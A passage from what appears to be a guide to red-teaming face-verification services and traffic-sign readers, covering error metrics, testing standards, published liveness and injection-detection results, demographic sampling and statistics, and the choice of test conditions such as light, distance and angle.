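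Retries help impostors as well. If a fake has a 5 per cent chance of passing on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has a 14 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. BixeLab counted a "Retry Required" response to a fake as a rejection but does not report whether the testers used all the retries a genuine user would get. A red team should give impostors and genuine users the same number of attempts and score single attempts and complete sessions separately.

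### APCER and BPCER

The two standard measures are the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), where "bona fide" means genuine.

APCER for one species = attacks of that species classified as genuine ÷ all attacks of that species

BPCER = genuine attempts classified as attacks ÷ all genuine attempts

If the detector classifies 3 of 60 face swaps as genuine, its APCER for face swaps is 5 per cent. If it flags 6 of 300 genuine attempts as attacks, its BPCER is 2 per cent. Laboratories also use the terms APCER and BPCER in injection tests.

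A detector normally gives each video a score and compares it with a threshold. A stricter threshold lowers the share of attacks missed (APCER) but raises the share of genuine inputs flagged (BPCER), so neither rate means much alone. Ngan and colleagues report the APCER at a BPCER of 1 per cent, which suits an airport gate with many honest travellers, and the BPCER at an APCER of 1 per cent, which suits a bank. At a BPCER of 1 per cent, one algorithm from the company ID R&D missed 42 per cent of one attack type. To cut the misses to 1 per cent, it would have had to flag 39.5 per cent of genuine images. In a red-team exercise, the team measures both rates at the threshold the owner has already chosen.

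Testers also need a rule for files that the software fails to process. Ngan and colleagues treat each one as a detected attack, which lowers the APCER if the file was fake and raises the BPCER if it was genuine. This is sensible for a bank that refuses any file it can't read. But a processing failure is weak evidence that the detector recognised a deepfake, so the team should also count these failures separately.

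### Why the worst species counts

The attacker chooses the species, so a low average offers little protection if one species works. These are the results for the same ID R&D algorithm at a BPCER of 1 per cent:

| Attack type | Images | APCER |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph or screen | 1,417 | 0% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 2% |
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 1,119 | 10% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 619 | 42% |
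| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 4,573 | 42% |

Pooling all the images gives an APCER of about 29 per cent. If NIST had added 10,000 more printed photographs and the algorithm had caught them all, the pooled figure would have fallen to about 13 per cent without any improvement in the software. The highest APCER for any one species would have stayed at 42 per cent. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection, therefore has testers report the APCER for each species separately and use the highest rate among species of similar difficulty.

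A species with few trials can have the highest rate by chance. The team should report the number of attempts beside each rate and retest the worst species with new fakes before drawing conclusions.

### Four checks and one final decision

"Liveness", "injection detection" and "deepfake detection" refer to different checks, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Liveness detection checks whether a live person is in front of the camera. Injection detection checks whether the pictures came from that camera, and deepfake detection checks whether AI made or altered them. Face matching checks whether they show the right person. Not every deepfake is injected, and an attacker can inject genuine footage of someone filmed without their knowledge, as panellists pointed out in Biometric Update's *IAD procurement, testing and deployment criteria clarified by expert panel*.

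| Attempt | Liveness | Injection detection | Deepfake detection | Face matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording of the victim on a tablet | Should reject | Nothing to find | Nothing to find | Will probably accept |
| The same recording, injected | May reject | Should reject | Nothing to find | Will probably accept |
| Face swap on a tablet | Should reject | Nothing to find | Should reject | Accepts a good swap |
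| Face swap, injected | May reject | Should reject | Should reject | Accepts a good swap |
| Live impostor with a morphed document photograph | Nothing to find | Nothing to find | Nothing to find in the live video | Should reject, but may accept |

Injecting the genuine recording is a useful control. If the service rejects that recording as often as the injected face swap, it is probably detecting the injection and may be unable to detect deepfakes at all. An attacker who found a new injection method would then get through with almost any fake.

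To score each check separately, testers need every check to assess every attempt. Many services stop at the first rejection, so the owner may have to switch the test copy to a mode that runs and logs all four checks.

The final decision needs its own score because multiplying the four checks' error rates is reliable only if the errors are independent. Suppose the team injects 200 face swaps. Injection detection misses 25 per cent of them, deepfake detection 40 per cent and liveness detection 80 per cent, while the matcher accepts 70 per cent. The service opens an account only if a fake passes all four checks. If the errors were independent, about 11 fakes would succeed (200 × 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.70). But the best fakes tend to pass several checks at once, so the real number might be 24. For complete tests with presentation attacks, ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines the impostor attack presentation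 accept rate, which counts a fake only if the system accepts the impostor as the victim.

### What the standards test

| Document | Status | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | International standard | How to test and report detection of fakes shown to the camera | Injection; a pass mark |
| CEN/TS 18099 | European technical specification, November 2024 | Injection attacks at three levels; errors on genuine users | Presentation attacks; cryptography; fakes rejected for poor quality |
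| ISO/IEC 25456 | Draft | Injection attacks, as an international standard | A final test method, until publication |
| FIDO certification | Industry scheme | Accuracy, fairness and resistance to fakes; injection in one programme | The customer's own procedures, such as human review |
| NIST SP 800-63-4 | US guidelines | Error limits for services | A complete test method of its own |

The division between the first two comes from a diagram in the ISO/IEC 30107 series that marks nine points where someone can attack a biometric system. iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection* explains that the ISO series covers only the first point, the camera. CEN/TS 18099 covers the second, where an attacker replaces the captured data before the software extracts the features of the face. Neither document covers the other seven, which include changing the match score or the stored reference,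 though an attacker with access to the database would not need a deepfake.

Under CEN/TS 18099, a laboratory first looks for an attack that gets past the system, then tries to reproduce it. If it succeeds, it rates the attack's difficulty on a points scheme like the attack-potential ratings used for security products. The scheme adds factors for how hard it is to obtain the victim's biometric data and how closely anyone watches the attempt. The result is mainly a judgement on whether the laboratory found a practical vulnerability at the chosen level (Basic, Substantial or High). An APCER, by contrast, estimates how often an attack species works. A bank needs both, because a rare success can be worth the effort if software can repeat the attempt thousands of times.

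Excluding poor-quality fakes makes sense, but it leaves a lot to the laboratory's judgment. Two laboratories with different quality standards can test the same product with fakes of very different strength.

Carta edits both CEN/TS 18099 and ISO/IEC 25456. Work on the ISO/IEC standard began in January 2025. In its *Ballot text for NP 25456 Biometric data injection attack detection*, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 37 anticipated certification schemes based on the standard. Allgrove expected the standard to take almost two more years to mature, according to Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* (2026). Buyers will therefore probably depend on the European document, CEN/TS 18099, until about 2028.

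European regulation has already made that document important. Qualified trust service providers, the companies that provide legally recognised electronic signatures and similar services, face an end-2026 deadline for attack tests that also covers face matching, according to Singal (2026) in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*. For identity checks at the "Extended" level of assurance, these providers need injection detection at the High level, according to Biometric Update's *Innovatrics biometric IAD certified by CLR Labs for High level protection*.

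The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies biometric products, has added requirements on injection attacks to its certification of biometric components. Version 5.0 of its face-verification requirements also requires more test subjects at Level 2 and sets lower limits for false acceptances and false rejections, to match NIST SP 800-63-4 more closely. *Battling deepfakes with certified identity verification* describes a shorter FIDO procedure for minor updates, which saves suppliers money. A red team should still ask what changed, since even a small update to a detector can alter its errors.

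NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines (SP 800-63-4) set the 7 per cent limit on accepted presentation attacks. For injection attacks, the guidelines refer to CEN/TS 18099, according to *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness*, a summary by the supplier iProov.

### Results from commercial laboratories

In October 2026 BixeLab tested Idemia Public Security's software with ten types of injected fake, including face swaps, morphs and avatar reenactments. None succeeded, and the software made two errors in 300 genuine transactions (0.67 per cent). Biometric Update's *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* gives a total of 900 attempts. Probably 600 of these were attacks and the other 300 were the genuine transactions, because BixeLab's test of another supplier, Aware, used 900 scenarios, including 600 injection attacks (ID Tech Wire, 2026). That would mean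 about 60 attacks of each type if BixeLab divided them equally, which is too few to rule out a success rate of a few per cent for any one type.

| Laboratory and supplier | Attacks | Species | Successes | Errors on genuine users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BixeLab, FaceTec | 48 injection | 4 | 0 | 1 in 50 |
| BixeLab, Aware | 600 injection | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| BixeLab, Idemia | Probably 600 injection | 10 | 0 | 2 in 300 |
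| BixeLab, HyperVerge | 630 injection | Not published | 0 | Not published |
| BixeLab, Verichains | 100 presentation | 4 | Not published | Not published; 40 attempts |
| iBeta, Sumsub | 900 presentation | 3 | 0 | At most 10% |

The Verichains test had eight subjects and was at Level 3, the highest of the usual levels for presentation attacks. Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance* quotes the laboratory confirming that it tested the product in compliance with ISO/IEC 30107-3. The statement describes how BixeLab ran the test, but the standard has no pass mark, so a buyer also has to ask for the APCER of each species.

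The American laboratory iBeta also calls its test of Sumsub's software Level 3, but it ran nine times as many attacks. Biometric Update's *Sumsub biometric liveness clears iBeta Level 3 PAD testing* reports 150 attacks on each of two phones with each of three species of fake, and up to 56 hours of work per fake. The testers used the phones' browsers, so the result may not apply to a bank that builds the software into its own app. Sumsub advertises no errors against attacks, but its software could still reject honest customers in up to 10 per cent of their attempts. iBeta allows a BPCER that high at this level, and the public letter leaves out Sumsub's actual figure.

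All the published success counts in the table are zero, partly because suppliers choose when to announce a test and few would advertise a failure. Incode's report is unusual for including attacks that worked. BixeLab's injection tests lack formal accreditation because the US programme that accredits the laboratory does not yet cover CEN/TS 18099. Its FaceTec letter covers only the stated software versions, configurations, datasets and conditions, so an owner should check that these match the live service.

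### Results from government tests

Government evaluations include results for products that did badly. In early 2023, NIST tested 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack images and videos and 21,000 genuine ones. Several developers' software detected printed photographs, screens and silicone masks well, but some attack types caused high error rates in every algorithm. For every type of impersonation, adding the scores of four good algorithms gave better results than using the best single algorithm.

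NIST ran the algorithms on stored files, so they all faced the same attacks. It did not test injection, requests for the user to move, or special camera hardware. Most of the files were still pictures, so the results may understate how well software designed for video performs. In a comparison with 79 attacks and 538 genuine recordings, one algorithm had to wrongly flag 19 per cent of genuine stills but only 2 per cent of the matching videos to keep its APCER at 1 per cent. The algorithms are also nearly four years old. The finding that will probably hold up best is that results varied widely between attack types.

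The US Department of Homeland Security tests complete systems with people in front of phones. In an earlier round with 661 volunteers, only four of 21 liveness systems kept their APCER within 3 per cent. ID R&D had the lowest BPCER of those four, at 8.5 per cent, according to its product page, *IDLive® Face*.

The department's later Remote Identity Validation Rally had separate tracks for face matching, documents and liveness. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the matching track used 1,632 volunteers and 16 suppliers' systems, five of which met all the goals. The liveness track was harder. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the six active systems, which ask the user to do something, met at least the minimum requirement for APCER,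 as did one of the 12 passive systems, which only analyse the pictures.

| System | APCER | BPCER | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive | 1.7% | Below 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |
| Idemia, active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| Active system A2 | 0% | About 6% | Met the goal |

System A2 stopped every attack but narrowly exceeded the 5 per cent limit for errors on genuine users. Paravision's result looks much better than any from the earlier round, but the two rounds used different attacks and volunteers, so the improvement may be smaller than it seems.

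Suppliers can also highlight the attack category in which they did best. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's passive system blocked every class C attack, the most expensive kind in the test. But Paravision's was the only passive system to meet the APCER requirement, so Aware's must have accepted too many of the cheaper fakes, which a criminal would choose anyway.

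In September 2026, DHS extended its RIVR testing programme to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents, according to Kimery (2026) in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*.

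## Choosing participants for demographic variation

A gang can send whichever member a face-verification service accepts most readily and choose victims who resemble that member, while an honest customer can only use their own face. A red team therefore needs volunteers varied enough to reveal demographic differentials, which are differences in an error rate between groups of people. Most of this work concerns the face service, since a traffic-sign reader doesn't detect people, but a car with a sign reader may well also have a pedestrian detector, which does.

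### Three separate questions

| Question | Who makes the attempts | Rate to compare between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system make more ordinary errors for some groups? | Genuine users, and impostors without an attack | False non-matches and false matches |
| Is the system easier to attack through some groups? | The same impostors, with the attack and with its controls | Attack gain |
| Does a defence turn away more genuine users in some groups? | Genuine users, with each check's result logged | BPCER |

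A liveness system can stop attacks and still wrongly reject some groups of real users more often than others. In the DHS liveness test with 661 volunteers, two of the six active systems stopped every attack. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that older users faced significantly more false rejections in 10 of the 12 combinations of active system and phone, while gender, race and skin tone made no consistent difference. A team that scored only the attacks, or compared only races and skin tones, would have missed the problem with age.

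Attack success rates can also hide a gap in ordinary errors. *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) measured how often a camera system recognised people on a watch list:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| No make-up | 42.6% | 52.5% |
| Random make-up | 31.7% | 35.8% |
| Adversarial make-up | 0.9% | 1.5% |

With the adversarial make-up, the system failed to recognise 99.1 per cent of the women and 98.5 per cent of the men, so the attack success rates are almost equal. The attack gain was 42 points for women and 51 for men because the system already missed more women without the make-up. The larger gain for men therefore does not show that they are easier to hide.

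### Which characteristics to vary

| Characteristic | Why it may change the result | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Older users may struggle with requested actions; children look smaller to a car | Age in years |
| Sex or gender | Hair, make-up and facial hair differ on average | The volunteer's own description |
| Skin tone | The camera may expose dark or pale skin badly | An instrument reading |
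| Height and build | A fixed camera sees tall and short people at an angle; a worn patch covers more of a small person | Height, and the patch's size relative to the body |
| Headwear | It can hide the hairline and shade the eyes | Type and position |
| Glasses | Lenses reflect light, and printed frames replace the usual pair | Whether the volunteer normally wears them |
| Disability | Some people cannot turn their head, follow a moving dot or speak on request | Requested actions the volunteer cannot perform |

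Few teams can vary all seven, so they should choose based on the system they are testing. Older and disabled volunteers matter more for testing a service that asks users to turn their heads than for one that analyses a single selfie. Disability is easy to forget. A large US government study of identity checks, described below, compared age, gender, race and skin tone but not disability.

Some people's everyday appearance may also resemble an attack. *FIDA* (2026) concerns backdoors, weaknesses that an attacker plants in a model during training and later activates with a trigger. Glasses, lip colour and facial hair can all be triggers, and some users have them anyway. A test of printed glasses should therefore include volunteers who wear ordinary glasses every day.

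### Measured skin tone and recorded ethnicity

Databases rarely contain measured skin tone. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), the police photographs came with a recorded race, but the other collections had only the country of birth, which NIST used as a rough substitute for race. NIST limited that analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

A team should record both ethnicity and skin tone, because together they help to locate a fault. Two people of the same ethnicity may differ more in skin tone than two people of different ethnicities. Ethnicity is also associated with face shape, hair and the number of similar faces in the training data, which a skin tone measurement doesn't capture. If errors increase with darker skin *within* each ethnic group, the team should suspect the camera or the lighting. If people with the same measured skin tone get different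 results depending on their ethnicity, the training data is a more likely cause.

To measure skin tone, the tester holds a colorimeter, a small instrument with its own light, against clean skin on the cheek or forehead. It returns the skin's lightness, L\*, and its yellowness, b\*. A common summary is the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) ÷ b\*), in degrees

Skin with L\* = 65 and b\* = 18 has an angle of about 40°, which counts as intermediate. Skin with L\* = 40 and b\* = 15 has an angle of −34°, which counts as dark. Averaging several readings reduces the effect of blemishes and uneven pressure.

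A cheaper method is to ask people to choose their own shade from a chart, such as the ten-shade Monk scale. This works remotely, but the answer depends on the person's screen and judgement. The test photograph is the worst source for skin tone because poor exposure, one of the faults the team is looking for, makes skin look darker or paler than it is.

*Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile, 2026) cites research showing that dark skin reflects 30 to 50 per cent less light than pale skin under standard lighting. Suppose a sensor records values up to 255, and in good light a pale cheek reads 100 and a dark one 60. If there is a bright window behind the person, the camera cuts its exposure to a quarter, so the cheeks read 25 and 15, and the darker face is closer to being lost in the sensor's noise. If there is a black wall, the camera quadruples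 its exposure. The darker cheek then reads 240, but the pale one would read 400, which is over the limit, so it becomes a featureless white patch.

The lighting in a room can change which people a service works best for. The team should test every volunteer under every lighting set-up and log how bright their cheek appears in the recorded image.

### Evidence on ordinary errors

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, its continuing comparison of face-matching algorithms, separates false non-matches from false matches. False non-matches depend heavily on the quality of the photograph, so under-exposed dark skin, over-exposed fair skin or a camera at the wrong height for a tall person can make them more common in one group. False match rates differ between groups even with excellent photographs, for instance because the training data contained few faces from one group. A bank can reduce false non-matches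 by giving better instructions for taking selfies, but it will probably need another algorithm or threshold to reduce false matches.

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, ran one of the most detailed recent tests of facial recognition for the police. For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), 401 volunteers described their own ethnicity, and the software searched for them in a set of about 180,000 police photographs that had equal numbers from each main ethnic group. The test covered identification rather than verification, but both rely on comparing faces.

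At one threshold, the software returned a false match in 0.04 per cent of searches for White volunteers who were not in the database, 4.0 per cent for Asian volunteers and 5.5 per cent for Black volunteers. The figure for Black volunteers averages a rate of 9.9 per cent for women and 0.4 per cent for men. At a stricter threshold, the software returned no false matches, but a gap appeared in correct matches. It found 97.9 per cent of Asian volunteers, 91.3 per cent of White volunteers and 86.9 per cent of Black volunteers. Asian volunteers had more false matches than White volunteers at one setting and more correct matches at the other, so a claim that software is "biased against" a group should specify the type of error and the threshold.

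Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* dates the version behind these results to 2020 and notes that the supplier has updated it several times since. The Home Office has bought a different algorithm and says tests found no statistically significant bias in it, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database.

Complete identity verification services also show demographic gaps. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024), 3,991 people tried to verify their identity with five commercial services on their own phones. The best service wrongly rejected 10.5 per cent of genuine users and the worst 53.1 per cent. One service rejected Black users and people with the four darkest shades on the Monk skin tone scale significantly more often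 than its average, while another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander users less often. The service with the highest rejection rate had no significant gap between groups, so the absence of a gap doesn't show that a service works well.

A rejection could come from the document check, the liveness check or the face matcher, and the published rates do not separate them. The results also leave out people who gave up before trying all five services. Those who struggled most may have been the most likely to give up, in which case the true error rates are higher than the published ones.

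For cars, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street photographs in which annotators had labelled people by apparent age and gender. The detectors missed 43.9 per cent of children and 23.8 per cent of adults, plausibly because children take up fewer pixels. On a smaller set of labelled people, the average difference between light and dark skin was only 0.4 percentage points. The detectors missed men and women equally often by day, but at night they missed 36.6 per cent of women and 33.2 per cent of men. These detectors are now old and the results may not hold for current cars, but they are a reason to include child-sized figures and night runs in tests. On the track, child-sized dummies can replace children.

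### Evidence on defences

Liveness research has paid less attention to demographic groups than face matching has, partly because most public datasets do not record them, as *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) points out. Using a dataset that does, Ntung and colleagues trained liveness detectors on African and East Asian faces and tested them on Central Asian faces, which were absent from the training data.

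| Detector | Genuine images flagged, African | Genuine images flagged, East Asian | Genuine images flagged, Central Asian | Attacks missed, Central Asian test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.38% | 0.18% | 10.44% | 0% |
| DeiT-S | 0.73% | 0.47% | 2.89% | 0% |

ResNet18 made no errors on the security test but rejected one in ten genuine images from the new group. Much of this gap comes from the threshold. At a different setting, both error rates would have been 1.9 per cent on the same images. *Demographic Bias in Presentation Attack Detection of Iris Recognition Systems* (2020) distinguishes *differential performance*, where the scores differ between groups whatever the threshold, from *differential outcome*, where the error rates differ at the threshold in use. Customers experience only the outcome, but engineers need the scores to decide whether to move the threshold or retrain the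 model.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a guide to deployed systems. The researchers added the new group and a new type of attack, silicone masks, at the same time, so the detection rate may be perfect because the masks were easy to detect. They also brightened each image by an amount that depended on the person's recorded ethnicity, which a bank's app would not know.

### Evidence on attacks

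There is little direct evidence on whether the success of patches or deepfakes varies with the participant's demographic group. No published test appears to have physically tried either attack with enough people from each group to give a reliable answer.

In the largest relevant study, *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) digitally added stubble, moustaches, lipstick and eye make-up to photographs of children and tested them on seven age-estimation models. On average, stubble made the models accept 20.8 per cent of the children they had previously judged to be under 13, and 61 per cent for the most vulnerable model. All four changes worked better on girls than on boys, and stubble worked especially well on Indian children. Comparing each altered picture with its original isolates the effect of the drawing,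 but the software drew the same marks on every face and so did not reproduce how real make-up varies with skin.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) altered photographs of celebrities so that AI models would mistake one person for another. The success rate was 62 per cent between White celebrities and at most 29 per cent in any pairing that involved a Black celebrity. However, each of these groups had only three people, and the researchers warn that pose, camera angle and composition could explain the difference.

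The resemblance between attacker and victim probably matters more than either person's group. In the DHS selfie-matching test, the median system's false match rate was about 11 times as high for impostors of similar demographics as for random ones, Mobile ID World reports. Two older studies found a similar pattern in deliberate attacks. *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks* (2020) found that pale-skinned men could impersonate other pale-skinned men more easily than anyone else. *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* (2022) found that attacks with make-up and painted scars succeeded more often when somebody enrolled in the system shared the attacker's gender and ethnicity.

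A red team that pairs its volunteers at random will understate the threat from a criminal who picks a victim who resembles them. The team should pair each impostor with at least one victim of the same sex and of similar age and appearance, and with one who differs in these respects. It should report results for the two kinds of pair separately.

### Difference, ratio and worst group

ISO/IEC 19795-10 is the international standard for measuring how a biometric system's performance varies between demographic groups. It covers how to assign people to groups, including by physical measurements such as skin tone, and how to calculate and report the variation. It does not settle how large a gap between groups a system's owner should tolerate.

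The answer can depend heavily on the measure. These are the National Physical Laboratory's false match rates for the ethnic groups with the lowest and highest rates, at four thresholds:

| Threshold | Lowest (White) | Highest (Black) | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 51.0% | 39.4 points | 4.4 |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 23.7% | 21.3 points | 9.9 |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 5.5% | 5.5 points | About 140 |
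| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.6 points | Undefined |

As the threshold rises, the difference between the groups' error rates shrinks and the ratio grows, so a supplier could describe the same change as an improvement or a decline. The difference better shows how much extra harm a group suffers. The ratio shows how unevenly the errors are distributed, but it becomes unstable when the lower rate is close to zero. At a threshold of 0.80, the ratio of 140 probably depends on a single false match among the White volunteers. NIST also divides the worst group's rate by the average over all groups, which gives a more stable ratio.

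For attacks, the rate for the worst group matters most, just as the rate for the worst attack species does. For false rejections, the team should report the worst group's rate and the difference between groups, along with the number of people used to calculate each figure.

Composite scores are less useful. *Algorithmic Fairness in Face Morphing Attack Detection* (2021) applied the fairness discrepancy rate to morph detectors:

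FDR = 1 − (αA + (1 − α)B)

A is the largest gap in APCER between any two groups, B is the largest gap in BPCER, and α sets their relative weight. A perfect score is 1. With equal weights, ResNet18's results above give 1 − (0.5 × 0.0029 + 0.5 × 0.1026), or about 0.95. The score is close to perfect even though the detector rejected one group more than 50 times as often as another.

### How many people

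Suppose 20 volunteers each try an attack 15 times. That makes 300 attempts but not 300 independent trials, because a volunteer who succeeds once will probably succeed again. Statisticians express this as a within-person correlation, ρ. If ρ is 0, one attempt is no guide to the same person's next. If ρ is 1, the attack either always or never works for a given person, so the other 14 attempts add nothing. The design effect is the factor by which the correlation reduces the value of the attempts:

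design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of attempts per person. With ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.3 = 5.2, and the 300 attempts are worth about 300 ÷ 5.2 = 58 independent ones. If the attack succeeds 60 times, the success rate is 20 per cent. The 95 per cent margin of error is about 10 points either way, not the 4.5 points that 300 independent trials would give.

Extra people help far more than extra attempts:

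| People | Attempts each | Total attempts | Worth, at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 300 | 58 |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 136 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 188 |
| 20 | 56 | 1,120 | 64 |

The last row matches the size of a physical experiment in *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,120 photographs of 20 people to test patterns painted on the face. Even if every photograph had tested the same pattern, they would have been worth only slightly more than the 300 attempts in the first row. With 20 people and this correlation, no number of photographs can be worth more than 67 trials.

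The National Physical Laboratory's results suggest that 0.3 is a realistic value for ρ. At the 0.80 threshold, 3,914 searches for 401 people produced a false match rate of 2.7 per cent with a standard error of 0.5 points. Independent searches would have given a standard error of 0.26 points, which implies a design effect of about 3.7 and a correlation of about 0.3. The same calculation for correct matches at the strictest threshold gives a correlation of about 0.17. Both estimates are rough because the published figures are rounded, and the correlation may differ under attack, so a team should estimate ρ from its own pilot trials.

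Comparisons between groups need many more people. If the 20 volunteers come from four groups of five, each group's 75 attempts give about as much information as 14 independent trials. If the true success rates in two groups were 20 and 40 per cent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 33 points, so the team could easily miss it. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, each group needs the equivalent of about 79 independent trials, which takes 42 people per group with 3 attempts each or 28 with 15 each. Small differences are impractical to detect. To check NIST's 25 per cent limit on demographic differences, a tester would need tens of thousands of independent attempts per group at the error rates that NIST allows.

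Testing many groups also raises the risk of false alarms. With 13 independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the chance of at least one is 49 per cent. Fatima and colleagues used one procedure to account for both this risk and repeated attempts by the same person. Their software drew 1,000 random samples of people from the original volunteers, allowing repeats and keeping each person's attempts together, and recorded the largest deviation in any group for each sample. The resulting margin of error applies to all groups at once. It was between 4.5 and 8.2 points, even with almost 4,000 people, so a group inside the margin may still get worse service.

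### Recruiting

A red team with 40 volunteers cannot measure how well an attack works in every demographic group, but it can start by trying the attack with a few people from each of many groups. If the results suggest that the attack works unusually well with one group, the team recruits new volunteers from that group and a comparison group. It bases its estimate only on the new volunteers, just as it scores a patch only on trials run after choosing that patch.

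Equal group sizes make comparisons easier but distort the overall rate. At a threshold of 0.70, the National Physical Laboratory's software returned a false match in 34 per cent of searches when all groups counted equally, but in 15 per cent when they were weighted to match the population of England and Wales. The team should therefore report each group's rate. If it also needs an average, it should weight the rates by each group's share of the owner's customers.

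The laboratory recruited its volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, who are probably better than most people at posing for a camera. For testing a bank's app, disability organisations and clubs for older people are more useful sources, provided the team pays for travel and offers an accessible room. A session that a participant abandons also counts as a result, because a real customer who gave up would not have opened an account.

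### Synthetic faces as substitutes

A team that cannot find enough people from one group may want to generate faces for that group instead. *Designing and Generating Diverse, Equitable Face Image Datasets for Face Verification Tasks* (2025) describes a benchmark of generated faces balanced by gender and race. Its pairs that should not match use the most similar faces of the same gender or race, which makes the test harder. Generated faces avoid most consent problems, and a team can make thousands of them to look for places where a face matcher might be weak.

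Generated faces are poor substitutes for volunteers in the rest of the test. A generated person cannot hold a phone, wear printed glasses or turn around when asked. A deepfake detector should reject a generated face, so its BPCER on such images is meaningless. If the generator's training data contained few members of a group, it may also draw them badly, and might repeat the same mistakes across a thousand faces. These are often the groups for which the team lacks volunteers.

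Borsukiewicz and colleagues used an image generator to add painted patterns to photographs of real people, then compared the results with paint on volunteers. The simulation overestimated how well the attacks worked but generally ranked the patterns and the face-recognition models in the right order. A team could therefore use generated images to choose which attacks and groups to test first, and measure error rates on real people. To check whether the simulation is equally accurate across groups, the team can compare results from generated and real faces in the groups for which it has both.

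## Choosing light, distance, weather and motion

A traffic-sign reader has to work at noon and at midnight, in rain and at 80 km/h, and a patch that succeeds in one of these situations may fail in another. The team can't test every situation, so it picks a few conditions to vary (called factors) and a few values of each (called levels).

### From operating conditions to test factors

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which its makers intend it to work. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), a standard for automated vehicles, provides a checklist for describing an ODD. It sorts conditions into scenery, such as signs and junctions; environmental conditions, such as rain and light; and dynamic elements, meaning other road users and the vehicle itself. The standard is mainly for cars that drive themselves in some conditions, but its categories suit a sign reader just as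 well. Older test plans may still refer to the British Standards Institution's *Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), which the institution withdrew in March 2025.

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) treats each condition as an attribute with a range of possible values. A red team can write down the same ranges and choose levels from them. Two levels show whether a factor matters, and a third shows whether its effect is gradual. These levels are examples for the sign reader:

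| Source | Factor | Example levels | Effect on a printed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental conditions | Light on the sign | 10, 1,000 and 50,000 lux | Shifts colours; adds noise or washes the pattern out |
| | Sun angle | Behind the car, to the side, behind the sign | Causes glare or shade |
| | Rain | None, light, heavy | Distorts the image; makes paper shiny |
| | Fog | Visibility of 1,000, 200 and 100 metres | Lowers contrast |
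| Scenery | Background | Sky, trees, shopfronts | Changes what the detector sees around the sign |
| Dynamic elements | Speed | 10, 50 and 80 km/h | Blurs edges; leaves fewer frames |
| Added by the team | Distance | 60 to 10 metres | Removes detail |
| | Viewing angle | 0, 30 and 60 degrees | Compresses the pattern |
| | Camera and image processing | Each version on sale | Changes colour, sharpness and noise |

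An attacker has no reason to stay within the ODD. If the car's manual excludes heavy snow but the dashboard still shows speed limits when it snows heavily, the team should test in those conditions too. ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions that a vehicle may meet, and calls for tests inside, outside and at the boundary of the ODD. The team should also ask whether the owner's description of the ODD is permissive or restrictive. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) explains that a permissive definition includes everything it doesn't exclude, while a restrictive one includes only what it lists. If the description never mentions fog, only the permissive reading puts fog inside the ODD.

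For the face-verification service, testers choose conditions from the owner's list of supported phones and its instructions to customers instead of the road taxonomy. Useful factors are the phone model, the distance from the face, the brightness and colour of the room's light, and whether a window is behind the user.

### Distance and viewing angle

Distance removes detail because fewer pixels cover the patch. For a simple camera:

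pixels across the patch = F × patch width ÷ distance

F = half the image width in pixels ÷ tan(half the horizontal field of view)

If the image is 1,280 pixels wide and the field of view is 60 degrees, F is 640 ÷ 0.577, or about 1,109. At 4 metres, an upright sheet of A4 paper covers 58 by 82 pixels, or about 4,800 in all. At 20 metres, it covers 12 by 16 pixels, or about 190. Many detectors shrink the image before they analyse it. If a detector halves the width to 640 pixels, the sheet at 20 metres covers only 6 by 8 pixels, and most of the pattern's colours merge.

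The apparent width of a flat patch shrinks with the cosine of the viewing angle, measured from head-on. The patch keeps 97 per cent of its width at 15 degrees, 87 per cent at 30 degrees and half at 60 degrees.

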